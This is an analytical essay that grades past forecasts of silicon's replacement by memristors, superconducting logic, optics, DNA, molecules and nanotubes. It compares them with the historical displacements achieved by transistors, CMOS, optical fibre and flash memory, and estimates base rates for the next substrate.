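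In October 2026 TetraMem, an American company, sent its MLX300 chip for manufacture. *TetraMem 12nm analog chip* (Peddie, 2026) reports that the chip can hold up to 64 million 4-bit numbers, or 32 megabytes, and that TetraMem aims for more than 50 trillion operations a second per watt. The smaller version of the language model BERT has about 110 million parameters, so it wouldn't fit. TetraMem's previous chip had passed its tests, but the new one's efficiency is still a target.

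HP's old partner, now called SK hynix, is also still experimenting. *SK hynix and TetraMem collaborate on experimental chip to bolster energy efficiency* (Shilov, 2026) reports that the memristor computing chip it built with TetraMem and the University of Southern California was efficient but did not demonstrate the technology's full potential. In November 2026, *In-Memory-Compute Research Platform Demo'd at electronica 2026* (Turudic, 2026) described Weebit's computing board, which is for researchers.

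All these chips come from silicon fabs, and the memristors in them depend on silicon transistors to select the cells and read the results. In 2012, Williams presented this compatibility with silicon manufacturing as an advantage, because the industry would resist a change of process. It made ReRAM easier to adopt, but as an addition to silicon chips rather than a replacement for them.

### Scores

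Williams's 2010 forecast described a product from HP and Hynix that would compete with flash on price and capacity, so Panasonic's microcontrollers don't fulfill it. Embedded ReRAM also doesn't justify grading his 2011 forecast as niche, because it stores programs inside other chips and doesn't compete with flash drives.

| Speaker and date | Claim | Horizon | Hedge | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
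| Williams, August 2010 | Memristor products match flash on price with twice the capacity | End of 2013 | A goal, "not a commitment" in Engadget's words | False |
| Williams, August 2010 | Memristors replace flash, DRAM, hard disks and possibly SRAM | "A sufficient amount of time" | "Possibly", for SRAM | Too vague to score |
| Parkin, in Scientific American, 2010 | A device uses racetrack memory | 2015 | "Expects" | False |
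| Scientific American, 2010 | New memories struggle to match flash on cost until flash reaches its limit | None | None | True so far |
| Williams, October 2011 | HP has a rival to flash on the market | April 2013 | "Planning" | False |
| Williams, October 2011 | HP has a competitor for DRAM | 2015 | None: "certainly" | False |
| Williams, October 2011 | Memristors replace SRAM | None | None | Too vague to score |
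| Williams, in Brown, 2012 | Memristor memory is technologically viable | End of 2013 | None | False: HP was still choosing materials in 2014 |
| MacSurfer, 2012 | Memristor hardware arrives at the end of 2014 at the earliest | End of 2014 | "At the earliest" | True on time |
| HP's roadmap, June 2014 | Memristor memory modules | 2016 | None | False |
| HP's roadmap, June 2014 | First small devices based on The Machine | 2017 | None | False |
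| Whitman, June 2014 | The Machine's architecture is available | 2020 | None | False: HP showed only prototypes, with DRAM |
| Fink and Williams, April 2015 | First prototype memristor memory chips | 2016 | "Could" | False |
| Intel and Micron, July 2015 | 3D XPoint revolutionises devices that need fast access to data | None | "Potential" | Too vague to score |
| Handy, August 2017 | 3D XPoint loses money for at least two years | 2019 | None | True on time |

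## Technologies that did displace an incumbent, and how long they took

HP's memristors and the other substrates described so far never displaced silicon, so we can't use them to estimate how long a successful replacement takes. Four technologies that did displace an incumbent are close enough to computing to compare: transistors, CMOS, optical fibre and flash memory. We time each from its first working device, because the idea can come decades earlier. According to Fowler, inventors had filed patents on field-effect transistors by 1928, but *Silicon Microelectronics Technology* dates the first working silicon field-effect transistor of the modern type to 1960.

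### Transistors and vacuum tubes

Bell Labs demonstrated a transistor on 23 December 1947, according to History of Computer Communications' *The Transistor*. Early transistors weren't much smaller than miniature tubes. Fowler recalls a tube engineer who tried transistors but went back to tubes because electrons travel faster in a vacuum than in a solid. The engineer didn't foresee that transistors would shrink until the electrons had hardly any distance to cover.

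The first transistor product was a hearing aid, which Sonotone sold from December 1952. It cost $229.50 and contained one transistor and two tubes, according to the Computer History Museum's *1952*. Tubes need power to heat their filaments, and wearers had to carry the batteries, so a hearing aid that used less power was worth a high price. By 1954, 97% of hearing aids used only transistors.

Transistors took longer to replace vacuum tubes in computers. In 1954, when Bell Labs built an all-transistor computer for the US Air Force, a transistor cost $20 and a tube $1 (PBS, *The First Transistorized Computer*, 1999). The armed forces paid the higher price because they wanted small machines that ran cool. From 1955 to 1960, the US government bought between 36% and 48% of the country's semiconductors each year. IBM decided in 1957 to stop basing new machines on tubes, and the Computer History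 Museum's *1953* reports that new computer designs were fully transistorised by 1960.

### CMOS and bipolar chips

Frank Wanlass of the early chipmaker Fairchild demonstrated CMOS in 1963, and RCA began selling a family of CMOS chips in 1968, but they hardly sold for years. The table combines early estimates from *Appendix A — Market Estimate Worksheets* with later ones from Dataquest's *Final Market Share Estimates* (1989). Digital chips that were neither CMOS nor bipolar mostly used only one type of field-effect transistor, so CMOS had to overtake those as well as bipolar chips.

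| Year | CMOS sales ($ million) | Bipolar digital sales ($ million) | CMOS share of all digital chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 | 7 | 442 | 1% |
| 1981 | 1,176 | 2,338 | 16% |
| 1985 | 3,884 | 3,684 | 28% |
| 1988 | 16,699 | 5,200 | 52% |

Bipolar sales more than doubled between 1981 and 1988, so the incumbent looked healthy by revenue alone. Tech Monitor reported that sales fell by 11% in 1989.

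CMOS displaced bipolar technology even though its transistors were slower. Sachs recalls that a CMOS chip could hold up to 200,000 transistors when a bipolar chip held perhaps 20,000. A simple processor therefore fitted on one CMOS chip, while a bipolar processor needed several and lost time sending signals between them. Bipolar chips also had four times as many defects per unit area. If defects fall at random and half of all CMOS chips of a given size work, only one in sixteen bipolar chips of the same size will. In 1991 the processor company MIPS had a CMOS chip running at 100 megahertz, while its bipolar chip ran at 60.

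Mainframes, the large computers that banks and governments use, were the last to switch from bipolar chips to CMOS. *IBM's S/390 G5 Microprocessor Design* (Slegel and Averill, 1999) reports that IBM announced its last bipolar mainframe in 1993 and its first CMOS one in 1994, but CMOS didn't match the bipolar machine's performance until 1997. IBM's 1998 CMOS processor chip had 25 million transistors and gave off about 25 watts of heat. The bipolar chips in 1990 mainframes gave off about as much heat with only 10,000 to 20,000 logic gates each, according to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *Shift of mainframe CPUs to CMOS*.

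### Optical fibre and long-distance telephony

In 1970 the glassmaker Corning produced the first fibre clear enough for telephone use, although it lost about 98% of the light in each kilometre. Telephone companies first carried customers' calls over fibre in 1977. AT&T's early system could send a signal 7 kilometres before it needed regenerating, far enough to keep the electronics inside the exchanges.

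By the mid-1980s, better fibre and a longer wavelength had raised the distance between regenerators to about 50 kilometres. According to a history from Optica, the optics society, only this kind of fibre could carry 280 megabits a second across the Atlantic, because coaxial copper cable had reached its practical limit. A 6,000-kilometre crossing needs about 120 regenerators at 50-kilometre spacing, but more than 850 at 7 kilometres.

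Fibre displaced microwave radio and satellite links as well as copper. MCI, an American long-distance company, started replacing its microwave links with fibre in 1983, according to Hagley's *Fiber Optics*. Satellites carried 60% of transatlantic traffic before the first transatlantic fibre cable opened in 1988, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Optical fibers gaining on satellites in telecommunications race*. Fibre probably gained most of the American long-distance market in about 1988. This estimate is based on a forecast in *Fiber Optics Communication* (1988) that carriers would have largely met their near-term goals for laying cable by then.

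### Flash memory and magnetic disks

Fujio Masuoka of Toshiba presented flash memory in 1984, and Intel began selling flash chips in 1988. In 1991 a company later called SanDisk sold a 20-megabyte flash drive for laptops at about $1,000, or $50 per megabyte. At that price flash couldn't compete with disks on capacity. Its use grew instead in cameras, phones and music players, where small size and resistance to knocks mattered more than capacity.

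Flash drives became the usual choice in new personal computers around 2018, although disks still cost less per gigabyte. A laptop disk spinning at 5,400 revolutions per minute must turn halfway around on average to reach the data, which takes 5.6 milliseconds. A flash drive responds in about a tenth of a millisecond. Once flash drives large enough for an ordinary user became affordable, many buyers chose speed over extra capacity.

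### How long the replacements took

| Technology | First device | First product | Most of its market | Lead time (years) | First device to most of its market (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors, in new computers | 1947 | 1952 | 1960 | 5 | 13 |
| CMOS, in digital chips | 1963 | 1968 | 1988 | 5 | 25 |
| Optical fibre, in long-distance telephony | 1970 | 1977 | About 1988 | 7 | 18 |
| Flash, in personal computers | 1984 | 1988 | About 2018 | 4 | 34 |
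| Median | | | | 5 | 21.5 |

The lead times are short partly because the first products were modest. The transistor took five years to appear in a hearing aid, but the first commercial transistor computers took about a decade.

The choice of market affects the last column. In 1962, American sales of transistors ($289 million) and receiving tubes ($295 million) were still almost equal, according to Electronics World's *$15.1-Billion Electronics Market in 1963* (1963). The United States Tariff Commission's *Electronic Receiving Tubes and Transistors* (1971) puts transistors slightly ahead in 1966, at $463 million to $444 million. Using 1966 for the transistor would raise the median only from 21.5 years to 22.

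A bigger problem is that these four technologies are in the table because they succeeded. The medians measure only how long successful technologies took, so they can't be used to estimate a new substrate's chance of success. By late 2026, 59 years had passed since IBM's superconducting flip-flop and 28 since the first nanotube transistors, and neither had led to a computer processor sold in volume.

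### Changes inside silicon manufacture

Judging by three of the largest changes, new ways of making silicon chips don't arrive any faster, even though the companies that need them already own the factories and have the money.

The first was a new insulator under the transistor's gate. Fowler reported in 1997 that the oxide there had thinned from 10 nanometres to 5 in five years, and that at 2 nanometres electrons would start to tunnel through it. If the thickness kept halving every five years, it would reach 2 nanometres in about 2004. The gate's effect on the channel depends on the insulator's dielectric constant, k, divided by its thickness. Silicon oxide has a k of 3.9 and hafnium-based insulators have about 20, so 5 nanometres of hafnium-based material works as well as 1 nanometre of oxide and leaks far less. Researchers made hafnium-oxide transistors around 2000, and Intel sold chips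 with high-k insulators and metal gates from 2007.

Fin-shaped transistors took longer. Hitachi researchers built one in 1989, wrapping the gate over an upright ridge of silicon so that it could shut off the current from several sides. But flat transistors were easier to make and still worked well, so chipmakers had little reason to change until the gates became too short to stop current from leaking. Intel sold the first processors with fins in 2012.

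Extreme ultraviolet lithography prints patterns with light of 13.5 nanometres, compared with 193 nanometres for the method it supplemented. Hiroo Kinoshita's group at the Japanese telephone company NTT projected the first images with such short wavelengths in the mid-1980s. Glass absorbs this light, so the machines use mirrors, each of which reflects only about 70% of the light that reaches it. After ten mirrors, less than 3% is left. Building a bright enough source took decades, even with the €1.38 billion that Intel, Samsung and TSMC agreed in 2012 to put into research at ASML, which makes the machines. The first phones with chips made this way went on sale in 2019.

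| Change | First device or image | First volume product | In use at Intel, Samsung and TSMC | Lead time (years) | First device to use at all three (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-k metal gates | About 2000 | 2007 | About 2012 | 7 | 12 |
| Fin-shaped transistors | 1989 | 2012 | 2015 | 23 | 26 |
| Extreme ultraviolet lithography | About 1986 | 2019 | 2023 | 33 | 37 |
| Median | | | | 23 | 26 |

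The median lead time for these changes is 23 years, compared with five for the full replacements. A new gate insulator had no early market like hearing aids, and it had to work the first time in processors with hundreds of millions of transistors. The longer lead time therefore doesn't mean that replacing a technology is easier than improving it. Once in a product, these changes spread quickly. They took a median of four years to get from the first product to all three companies, while the replacements took a median of 15.5 years to win most of their markets.

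So the incumbents' money and tools seem to have sped up adoption more than development. The comparison is rough, since there are only three cases and fins were held back partly because nobody needed them. Money and tools also didn't guarantee success. In 1997 Fowler called X-ray contact lithography the only tool shown to be capable of making large circuits with 100-nanometre features, but chipmakers never adopted it for mass production.

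### What the successes shared

All four replacements started with buyers who would pay extra for one advantage. Hearing-aid wearers and the armed forces paid for low power, as did digital watch makers, who were early CMOS customers. Camera owners wanted storage that could survive being knocked. Telephone companies needed capacity on their busiest routes. The Fiber Optic Association puts long-distance links at about 10% of the telephone network's route miles, but each carried the combined traffic of whole cities. Lines to individual customers made up 80%, and many are still copper.

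Three of the four also worked with existing factories or equipment. Silicon factories made CMOS, fibre connected to ordinary exchanges, and flash drives could plug into the sockets made for disks. The transistor, however, needed different factories and redesigned circuits. RCA's tube plant in Cincinnati briefly made a few types of transistor before the company decided to close it. Compatibility therefore helps, but a new technology doesn't need it if its advantage is large enough. The transistor's advantage kept growing, and its average price fell from $20 in 1954 to 66 cents in 1966.

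The incumbents were stalling too, though usually in only one respect. Tubes needed hot filaments, transoceanic coaxial cable had reached its maximum capacity, and disks couldn't spin much faster. Heat limited bipolar chips, but they were still improving in the mid-1990s, and one company did well by staying with them.

### How IBM rejected CMOS

IBM dropped CMOS early on, but the rest of the industry later forced the company to return to it. Mody calls this the most famous of several such mistakes at IBM. The decision made sense at the time because bipolar circuits were the fastest available and IBM's mainframe customers paid for speed.

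By the early 1990s, mainframe makers had to choose a chip technology again. IBM and Fujitsu picked single-chip CMOS processors for their 1995 machines. Hitachi combined improved bipolar technology with some CMOS, and its machines were three to four times as fast. According to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan, customers at the top of the market overwhelmingly preferred Hitachi's machines, and its business grew for another three or four years. Then CMOS caught up, and after 2000 Hitachi used IBM's CMOS chips. The museum puts the catch-up in 1999 and IBM's engineers put it in 1997, probably because the museum is comparing CMOS with Hitachi's faster machines.

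IBM had good reasons for turning down both superconducting logic and CMOS, but it was wrong about CMOS, so rejection by a leading company is weak evidence against a technology. CMOS survived because other companies were already selling it for uses IBM didn't care about, and those sales paid for the improvements that eventually made it fast. Superconducting logic had no comparable market to support it after IBM stopped developing it.

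### Working computers that lost to the transistor

Some rivals of the transistor got much further than the substrates in the earlier case histories but still lost. In 1954, when junction transistors were much slower than tubes, the mathematician John von Neumann applied for a patent on a different kind of logic. Eiichi Goto independently had the same idea in Japan.

Landauer describes their circuit as an electrical resonator driven at twice its natural frequency. It oscillates at half the driving frequency in one of two opposite phases, which represent 0 and 1. If three such circuits feed a fourth as it starts up, the fourth settles into the phase that most of them have. Fixing one of the three inputs at 0 makes an AND gate, and fixing it at 1 makes an OR gate. A weak input can set the phase, and the drive then builds the oscillation up to full strength, so the circuit provides both gain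 and signal restoration.

Japanese laboratories and companies built working computers with parametric logic in the late 1950s, using cheap and durable magnetic cores. But an oscillation needs many cycles to build up, so these machines ran at only tens of thousands of steps a second. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology already had a transistor computer running at 5 megahertz in April 1956. Parametric logic met the technical requirements that optical and molecular switches failed to meet, but the transistor improved too quickly for it to compete.

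Sperry Rand made a similar bet on magnetic amplifiers, which switch signals with magnetic cores. In a 1956 press release, it promised an era in which "filament tubes and transistors will be outmoded". It was right only about tubes. The company sold computers based on magnetic amplifiers, but its engineers had to redesign the LARC, a supercomputer for a nuclear weapons laboratory, with transistors. The LARC arrived about two years late and cost $19 million instead of $2.85 million. Sperry Rand introduced its first transistor computer in December 1961, about two years after IBM.

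### Old and new side by side

Mody rejects the familiar story of clean replacements and adopts the business historian Jonathan Zeitlin's argument that companies facing an uncertain future hedge their bets, so they usually mix old and new technologies. Mody's main example is IBM's System/360 of 1965, perhaps the most commercially important computer ever, whose circuits were a cross between separate transistors and integrated circuits.

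The successful replacements in this section fit his argument well. The first transistor hearing aid was two-thirds tubes. A US government computer of 1950 had 747 tubes and 10,500 semiconductor diodes. Hitachi's last bipolar mainframes contained CMOS. Electronics World noted in 1963 that forecasters had predicted the end of the tube industry many times. American factories still shipped 185 million receiving tubes in 1970, ten years after designers stopped putting them in new computers. Disks still hold much of the data in large data centres.

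A forecast that one technology will replace another needs to name the use, because no scoring rule can determine which use a vague forecaster meant. The transistor replaced the tube in hearing aids within seven years of its invention and in new computers within 13, but television makers were still switching after 23. A forecast that "transistors will replace tubes by 1960" would therefore have been right for hearing aids and new computers but wrong for televisions.

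A niche technology can later replace the incumbent. In 1971 CMOS had 1% of digital chip sales, and a fair grader would have called it a niche technology. Its growth was a better clue to its future. From 1971 to 1981 its sales rose by about 67% a year, compared with 18% for bipolar digital chips. Resistive memory, sold inside microcontrollers since 2013, is now as old as CMOS was in 1981, but it has only a tiny share of memory sales, whereas CMOS had about a sixth of its market by then.

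## What the forecasts have in common and where they differ

The score tables in the case histories list 66 forecasts, nearly all about seven substrates: superconductors, gallium arsenide, light, DNA, single molecules, carbon nanotubes and memristors. Twenty-one are too vague to score, three have deadlines that haven't passed, and one, IBM's 1980 estimate for Josephson chips, never got a fair test. Of the remaining 41 forecasts, 14 were true, two came true late and 25 were false.

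### Which forecasts came true

| Kind of forecast | True on time or so far | True late | False | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Product or prototype | 0 | 0 | 18 | 18 |
| Niche | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Sceptical | 13 | 0 | 0 | 13 |
| All | 14 | 2 | 25 | 41 |

The product row is the most informative. The case histories cover substrates that failed to displace silicon, so forecasts of replacement by now had to be false and sceptics had to look good. But a substrate can reach the market on schedule and still lose. Nothing about the choice of cases required the Cray-3 to miss its delivery date, or HP to miss every date it gave for memristor memory. HP and its staff made nine of the 18 product forecasts, and the other nine failed too. (Optane isn't in the tally because the tables give no launch forecast for it. It did go on sale, in 2017.)

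Niche forecasts did better, but the evidence is limited. All three successes were about optical technology, and Garfinkel's forecast that optical parts would spread without anyone building a fully optical computer could equally be classed as sceptical. No forecast was graded "true only in a niche". When a substrate did find a use, it was usually different from the one forecast. Gallium arsenide, for example, was used in phone amplifiers.

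The scoring rules also favour sceptics, since undated doubts can be graded under them but undated promises can't. Only six of the 13 sceptical forecasts had a date, and all six were right. But sceptics have been wrong about other new technologies. *Moore's Law at 40* (Moore, 2006) describes critics of the first integrated circuits. Factories of the time got 10% to 20% of their transistors to work, so the critics multiplied 0.2 by itself eight times and concluded that only about one eight-transistor circuit in 390,000 would work. By 1965 Moore's laboratory at Fairchild had a circuit with about 60 components.

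| Speaker | True on time or so far | True late | False | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inventors and researchers in the field | 2 | 0 | 12 | 14 |
| Companies and government programmes | 1 | 0 | 6 | 7 |
| Journalists and news outlets | 7 | 2 | 6 | 15 |
| Outside experts | 4 | 0 | 1 | 5 |

Journalists forecast more accurately than inventors, which is surprising given how often journalists exaggerated. They did better because nine of their 15 scoreable forecasts were sceptical or about niches, compared with three of the inventors' 14. Every sceptical forecast was right and every replacement or product forecast was wrong, whoever made it. Most of the journalists' wildest claims had no date and are among the 21 forecasts that are too vague to score.

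Forecasts with shorter horizons were hardly more accurate. Excluding the sceptics' forecasts, 14 of the 17 that looked no more than about five years ahead were false, including Cray's forecast about his own machine a year ahead. All nine that looked further ahead were false, as were two that promised results in the "near future" or "near term".

Hedged forecasts came true about as often as unhedged ones. Of the 28 forecasts that weren't sceptical, 18 included a word such as "could", "hopes" or "expects", and two of those (11%) came true, one of them late. Of the ten without a hedge, one (10%) came true, also late. If the hedged forecasts were independent and each had an even chance of coming true, two or fewer of the 18 would come true about once in 1,500 times. If each had a one-in-five chance, that would happen about a quarter of the time. The hedges were therefore reasonable if they meant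 "probably not", but most readers probably didn't take them that way.

### A base rate for the next substrate

Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance of success on the next attempt from past results. Applied here, it assumes that every new substrate has the same unknown chance p of replacing silicon in general-purpose logic, and that all values of p from 0 to 1 are equally likely before any evidence. After s successes in n attempts, the estimated chance of success next time is (s + 1)/(n + 2). With no successes among seven substrates, that is (0 + 1)/(7 + 2) = 1/9, or about 11%.

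Seven failures are too few for a precise estimate of p, the chance that a given substrate succeeds. If p were 30%, seven failures in a row would still happen about 8% of the time. Under Laplace's rule of succession, the next substrate has an 11% chance of succeeding, and the chance that at least one of the next five succeeds is 1 − 8/13, or 38%.

The bigger problem is that the estimate depends on which cases we count. We chose these seven because people remember them, and people remember them because somebody spent a lot of money on them or promoted them heavily. In 1989 Landauer listed other logic schemes that had come and gone: Gunn-effect logic (based on microwave oscillations in gallium arsenide), tunnel diodes, ferrite cores, pairs of light emitters and light-sensitive conductors, fluid logic and parametric microwave circuits. The estimate falls if we add those six and rises if we add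 the vacuum tube and the transistor, which did displace the standard switch of their day.

| What counts as an attempt | Successes | Attempts | Estimate for the next one |
|---|---|---|---|
| The seven substrates | 0 | 7 | 11% |
| The same, plus six from Landauer's list | 0 | 13 | 7% |
| All of those, plus the tube and the transistor | 2 | 15 | 18% |
| The seven as a single attempt, because they share a cause of failure | 0 | 1 | 33% |

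The last row is an extreme case, but the worry behind it is serious. All seven substrates competed with the same silicon industry during the same few decades. If they all lost because silicon was improving unusually fast, their failures are closer to one piece of evidence than to seven, and we can infer little from them about what would happen if silicon's improvement slowed.

Some of the seven may still succeed. The six other than gallium arsenide have had about 206 years in total, counting from each one's first logic or memory device to 2026. Applying the rule year by year gives each substrate about a 0.5% chance of success a year, or 5% a decade. This assumes that the chance is the same every year and that research never stopped, and neither is true.

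I would therefore be wrong to call 11% a measurement.

It is a starting point. Evidence about a particular substrate, such as whether it has gain or anyone has built a large circuit from it, should change the estimate substantially.

### Why the forecasts failed

The usual explanation for why rivals have not replaced silicon is that silicon kept improving. Solomon wrote in 2002 that CMOS was replacing other solutions everywhere, "rather than the other way around". One way to test this explanation is to ask whether each rival would have replaced silicon if silicon had stopped improving when work on the rival began, or when its backers made their forecasts.

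Three of the rivals might have beaten silicon in some respect if silicon had stopped improving when the forecasts were made. IBM's planned Josephson computer would have been far faster than its best mainframe of 1978, if anyone had managed to build the cache. The Cray-3 would have competed with the silicon of 1988 instead of 1993. Optane, the marketed product closest to HP's planned memristor memory, cost less per gigabyte in 2017 than flash had in 2010.

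The other four would still have lost to silicon. Huang's optical processor was far slower than silicon chips already on sale. A desktop computer of 1994 could have solved Adleman's puzzle in a millisecond. The molecular memory of 2007 had 30 bits that were shown to work. The nanotube processor of 2019 had 14,000 transistors, while silicon processors had passed a million before anyone made a nanotube transistor. The main error in these four cases was to treat a device as if it were nearly a computer.

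Speed figures encouraged that error. *The Limits of Chip Technology* (Lindsay, 1993) lists ten ways to state how fast a chip technology is, from a theoretical value to the time a customer waits for an answer. A gate measured while driving nothing else can look five or ten times faster than it would be in use. The highest figures came from simple oscillators. One diode had reached 712 gigahertz, but its makers had aimed it at the test equipment instead of wiring it up, and Lindsay saw no immediate use for it in processors.

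Forecasters also left out manufacturing. Landauer pointed out in 1989 that smaller devices have to be more reliable than the ones they replace, because designers will use more of them. A chip with 1,000 times as many switches is as reliable as before only if each switch fails 1,000 times less often. He called introducing new device physics "the easy part". Williams later said much the same about memristors, but he did not make his forecast dates more cautious.

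### Enthusiasts and critics

Landauer argued that such errors lasted because research rewards enthusiasm. Advocates start publicising their ideas before they have learned everything a logic device has to do. Officials renew grants they have approved because they want to show that the decision was sound. Critics have little reason to speak up, and they aren't cited or invited to conferences. He wrote that in many cases people eventually realised that the flaws had been understood early on.

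Landauer (1990), in *Advanced technology and truth in advertising*, thought it reasonable that most new proposals fail, but objected that scientists promoted them with so little opportunity for criticism. By 1997 he thought the problem was getting worse. Competition for grants and jobs had made publicity more important, and scientists had to keep publishing the same message because readers would otherwise assume they had changed their minds.

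The tally is consistent with this account. People and organisations developing a rival to silicon made 21 of the 41 scoreable forecasts, and only three of those were sceptical. Outside experts made five. But companies did hear from internal critics. Most of IBM's task force voted to cancel the Josephson programme three years before the company cancelled it. Incentives therefore explain the public record better than how companies spent their money.

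Landauer worked for IBM, which had good reason to prefer transistors, but he didn't dismiss everything new. He thought Josephson logic had deserved a serious look. In the 1990 paper he also put neural networks in a separate category, because "something seems to be coming out of this field after several decades". He was right, although the neural networks that succeeded run on silicon.

### Forecasts of silicon's end

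Backers of five of the seven substrates argued that silicon, or silicon memory, would soon reach its limits. Backers of the other two, light and DNA, mostly promised speed or parallel operation. In the press, the Los Angeles Times' *Quantum Leaps* (May 1997) also argued that chips were nearing their limits and presented an exotic technology as a source of hope. It quoted Atiq Raza of the chipmaker AMD, who said the industry was "hitting a wall" with silicon but also that Moore's law was far from finished.

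The table scores these forecasts together with some that expected silicon to continue. None of them is in the tally of 66.

| Speaker and date | Claim | Horizon | Hedge | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critics in 1977 and 1986 | Printing chips with light is finished | At once | None | False |
| Lindsay, January 1993 | Silicon stays dominant | 2003 | None | True on time |
| Lindsay, January 1993 | The insulator under the gate can't keep thinning at the same rate | 2010 | None | True on time |
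| Industry experts, in the Los Angeles Times, May 1997 | A fab costs $10 billion or more | "Soon after the turn of the century" | "At current rates of growth" | True late, in the 2010s |
| Gelsinger, 2001 | Moore's law continues | 2011 | "Appears" | True on time |
| Gelsinger, April 2002 | Processors run at 30 gigahertz | 2010 | None | False |
| Moore, 2006 | Transistor counts keep growing | 2016 | "A decade or so" | True on time, though growth slowed |
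| Industry roadmap, 2010 | Transistor counts double only every three years | From the end of 2013 | None | Roughly true on time |
| Haensch of IBM, 2014 | Silicon scaling runs out of steam | 2020 | None | False |
| Yeric, October 2019 | Silicon transistors stop benefiting from shrinking | Before 2030 | "Most experts agree" | Still open |

The early predictions of the end of optical printing come from Semiconductor Engineering's *Favorite Forecast Fallacies* (2014), and the roadmap's forecast comes from A Medley of Potpourri's *Moore's law* (2014).

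Forecasters did best when they identified one quantity that couldn't keep changing. Lindsay noticed that if Intel's trends continued, the gate's insulator would be about one atom thick by 2010. Keast (2006), of MIT Lincoln Laboratory, reported that thinning had stopped in 2003 at about 1.2 nanometres, or three to four atomic layers. Processor speeds had also stalled for the first time in 35 years, below 4 gigahertz.

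But when one trend ended, the others continued. Chipmakers changed the insulator and then the transistor's shape, and kept adding transistors. In the 1990s the National Academies published a calculation that a plain silicon transistor couldn't have a channel much shorter than 100 nanometres. The calculation assumed evenly distributed impurities and an insulator 3 nanometres thick, and engineers later changed both. Most arguments that silicon is finished are weak for the same reason: they assume a fixed design when estimating how small transistors can get.

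Optimists about silicon made the opposite mistake by overestimating how fast chips would become. In *Microprocessors for the New Millennium*, Gelsinger (2001) expected Moore's law to last another decade but warned that power would limit what designers could do with it. A year later Gelsinger, then Intel's chief technology officer, forecast 30-gigahertz processors by 2010. In February 2002 the New York Times published an article titled *The Increase In Chip Speed Is Accelerating, Not Slowing* (Markoff 2002). Intel had a 3.8-gigahertz chip by November 2004, but because of the power limits Gelsinger had warned about, standard processors still hadn't doubled that speed ten years later.

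Engineers grew wary of predicting the end of silicon scaling. Mark Bohr of Intel joked that it was "always 10 years away", according to The Chip Letter's *Moore on Moore*. King (2005), in *Taking Silicon to the Limit*, expected new materials and structures to help shrink transistors well below 10 nanometres. She was right about the materials and structures. She gave no date for reaching that size, and gates in commercial chips were still longer than 10 nanometres in the early 2020s.

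### Slower scaling in the 2020s

Progress in silicon has become slower and more expensive. Processor designers report that it has lagged behind Moore's law since about 2010, according to the encyclopedia article *Moore's law*. In *The ICs of 2030*, Yeric (2019), a researcher at the chip designer Arm, put the price of an extreme ultraviolet printing machine at about $110 million and that of its successor at more than $250 million. If the trend continued, a machine would cost $1 billion by 2030. Yeric noted that people who bet on continued shrinking had been right for five decades, but reported that most experts expected the benefits to run out.

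Slower silicon scaling does help rivals. If silicon's density doubles every two years, a rival's tenfold lead lasts 6.6 years. If it doubles every three years, the lead lasts ten, which is long enough to develop a product. Some evidence suggests that a stall in one type of silicon device is enough for a rival to enter the market. Resistive memory found its market inside microcontrollers, where the competing kind of flash had nearly stopped shrinking.

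Slower progress in silicon doesn't help a substrate that can't yet support large, reliable circuits. Light, DNA, molecules and nanotubes would have lost even if silicon had stopped improving. Rising costs can also hurt the alternatives, because most of them now depend on silicon fabs. Yeric's example of a cheaper way to make small patterns was DNA that folds itself into shapes. A Caltech group had used about $20 worth of it to make roughly a billion copies of the Mona Lisa, each 700 nanometres wide. But Yeric called its use in chips highly speculative, and said nobody had a concrete plan for making a processor this way by 2030.

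Silicon's slowdown weakens the argument that it will always improve faster than its rivals, and matters most for substrates that already work at scale. It does not solve the problems of gain, yield and manufacture.

### How other technology forecasts did

Technology forecasts have a mixed record, but those about computing are usually more accurate. In *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, Albright (2002) checked 100 innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had said in 1967 were very likely by the end of the century. A panel judged fewer than half of the forecasts good and timely. About 80% of those in computers and communication were right, compared with at most 50% in any other field.

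In a review for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser (2017) reports that eight experts rated each forecast on a five-point scale and that about 45% passed. Kahn and Wiener had written that they would probably agree with 90% to 95% of the list. They gave odds of up to five to one in favour for a second list of "less likely" innovations, which implies that each of the first hundred had a better than 83% chance of happening. By that standard, 45% is a poor result. The worst-rated forecasts included human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives.

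Kott and Perconti (2018) found higher accuracy in a later study, *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*. They had ten US Army scientists grade 81 forecasts from the 1990s about ground warfare in 2020. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average grade was 0.76. Forecasts about gathering and processing information averaged 0.87, and those about weapons, vehicles and protection averaged 0.65.

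Their standard was easier to meet than the one in the case histories. A technology passed if anyone in the world was selling it or using it experimentally, or had a fully tested prototype, whether or not it had replaced anything. Even by that standard, perhaps only two of the 25 false forecasts would count as correct, both about memristor chips, because Panasonic was already selling resistive memory in 2013.

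Other results depend just as much on how the forecasts were graded. A 2013 study by Fye and colleagues, which Kott and Perconti cite, counted a forecast as successful if the event happened within 30% of the stated horizon. About 38% of forecasts with horizons up to ten years passed, as did 14% of those with longer horizons. None of the 25 failures would pass with that allowance. By contrast, *Development of a Group Judgment Process for Forecasts of Health Care Innovations* (Shekelle and Goldman, 2018) reported that experts judged 15 of 17 medical forecasts from 2001 close to correct or at least "directionally correct". That is a generous test, and the forecasters had also failed to predict three breakthroughs.

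The programmer Dan Luu graded the predictions of well-known futurists and gave the inventor Ray Kurzweil 7% and the physicist Michio Kaku 3%. Kurzweil claims 86% for himself. Luu found that people with deep knowledge of a field did much better, but he chose those people from memory, so the comparison is biased. The inventors in the case histories also had deep knowledge of their devices, but 12 of their 14 scoreable forecasts were false. They often knew much less about the system the device had to fit into, and they had a stake in the outcome.

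### Why computing forecasts did well and these did badly

Albright suggested that the computing forecasts of 1967 succeeded because computers were already getting steadily better and cheaper, and the trend continued. Most of that improvement came from silicon. Forecasts that light or DNA would replace silicon went against this trend, unlike the forecast that businesses would use computers everywhere, which relied on it.

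The successful forecasts described what computers would do without specifying what they would be made of. One of the best-rated forecasts predicted cheap, high-capacity communication, "perhaps using satellites, lasers, and light pipes". A forecast like this is more likely to come true because any of several technologies could fulfill it. If three independent technologies each have a 30% chance of providing a capability, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%, while a forecast that names one of the three has a 30% chance of being right.

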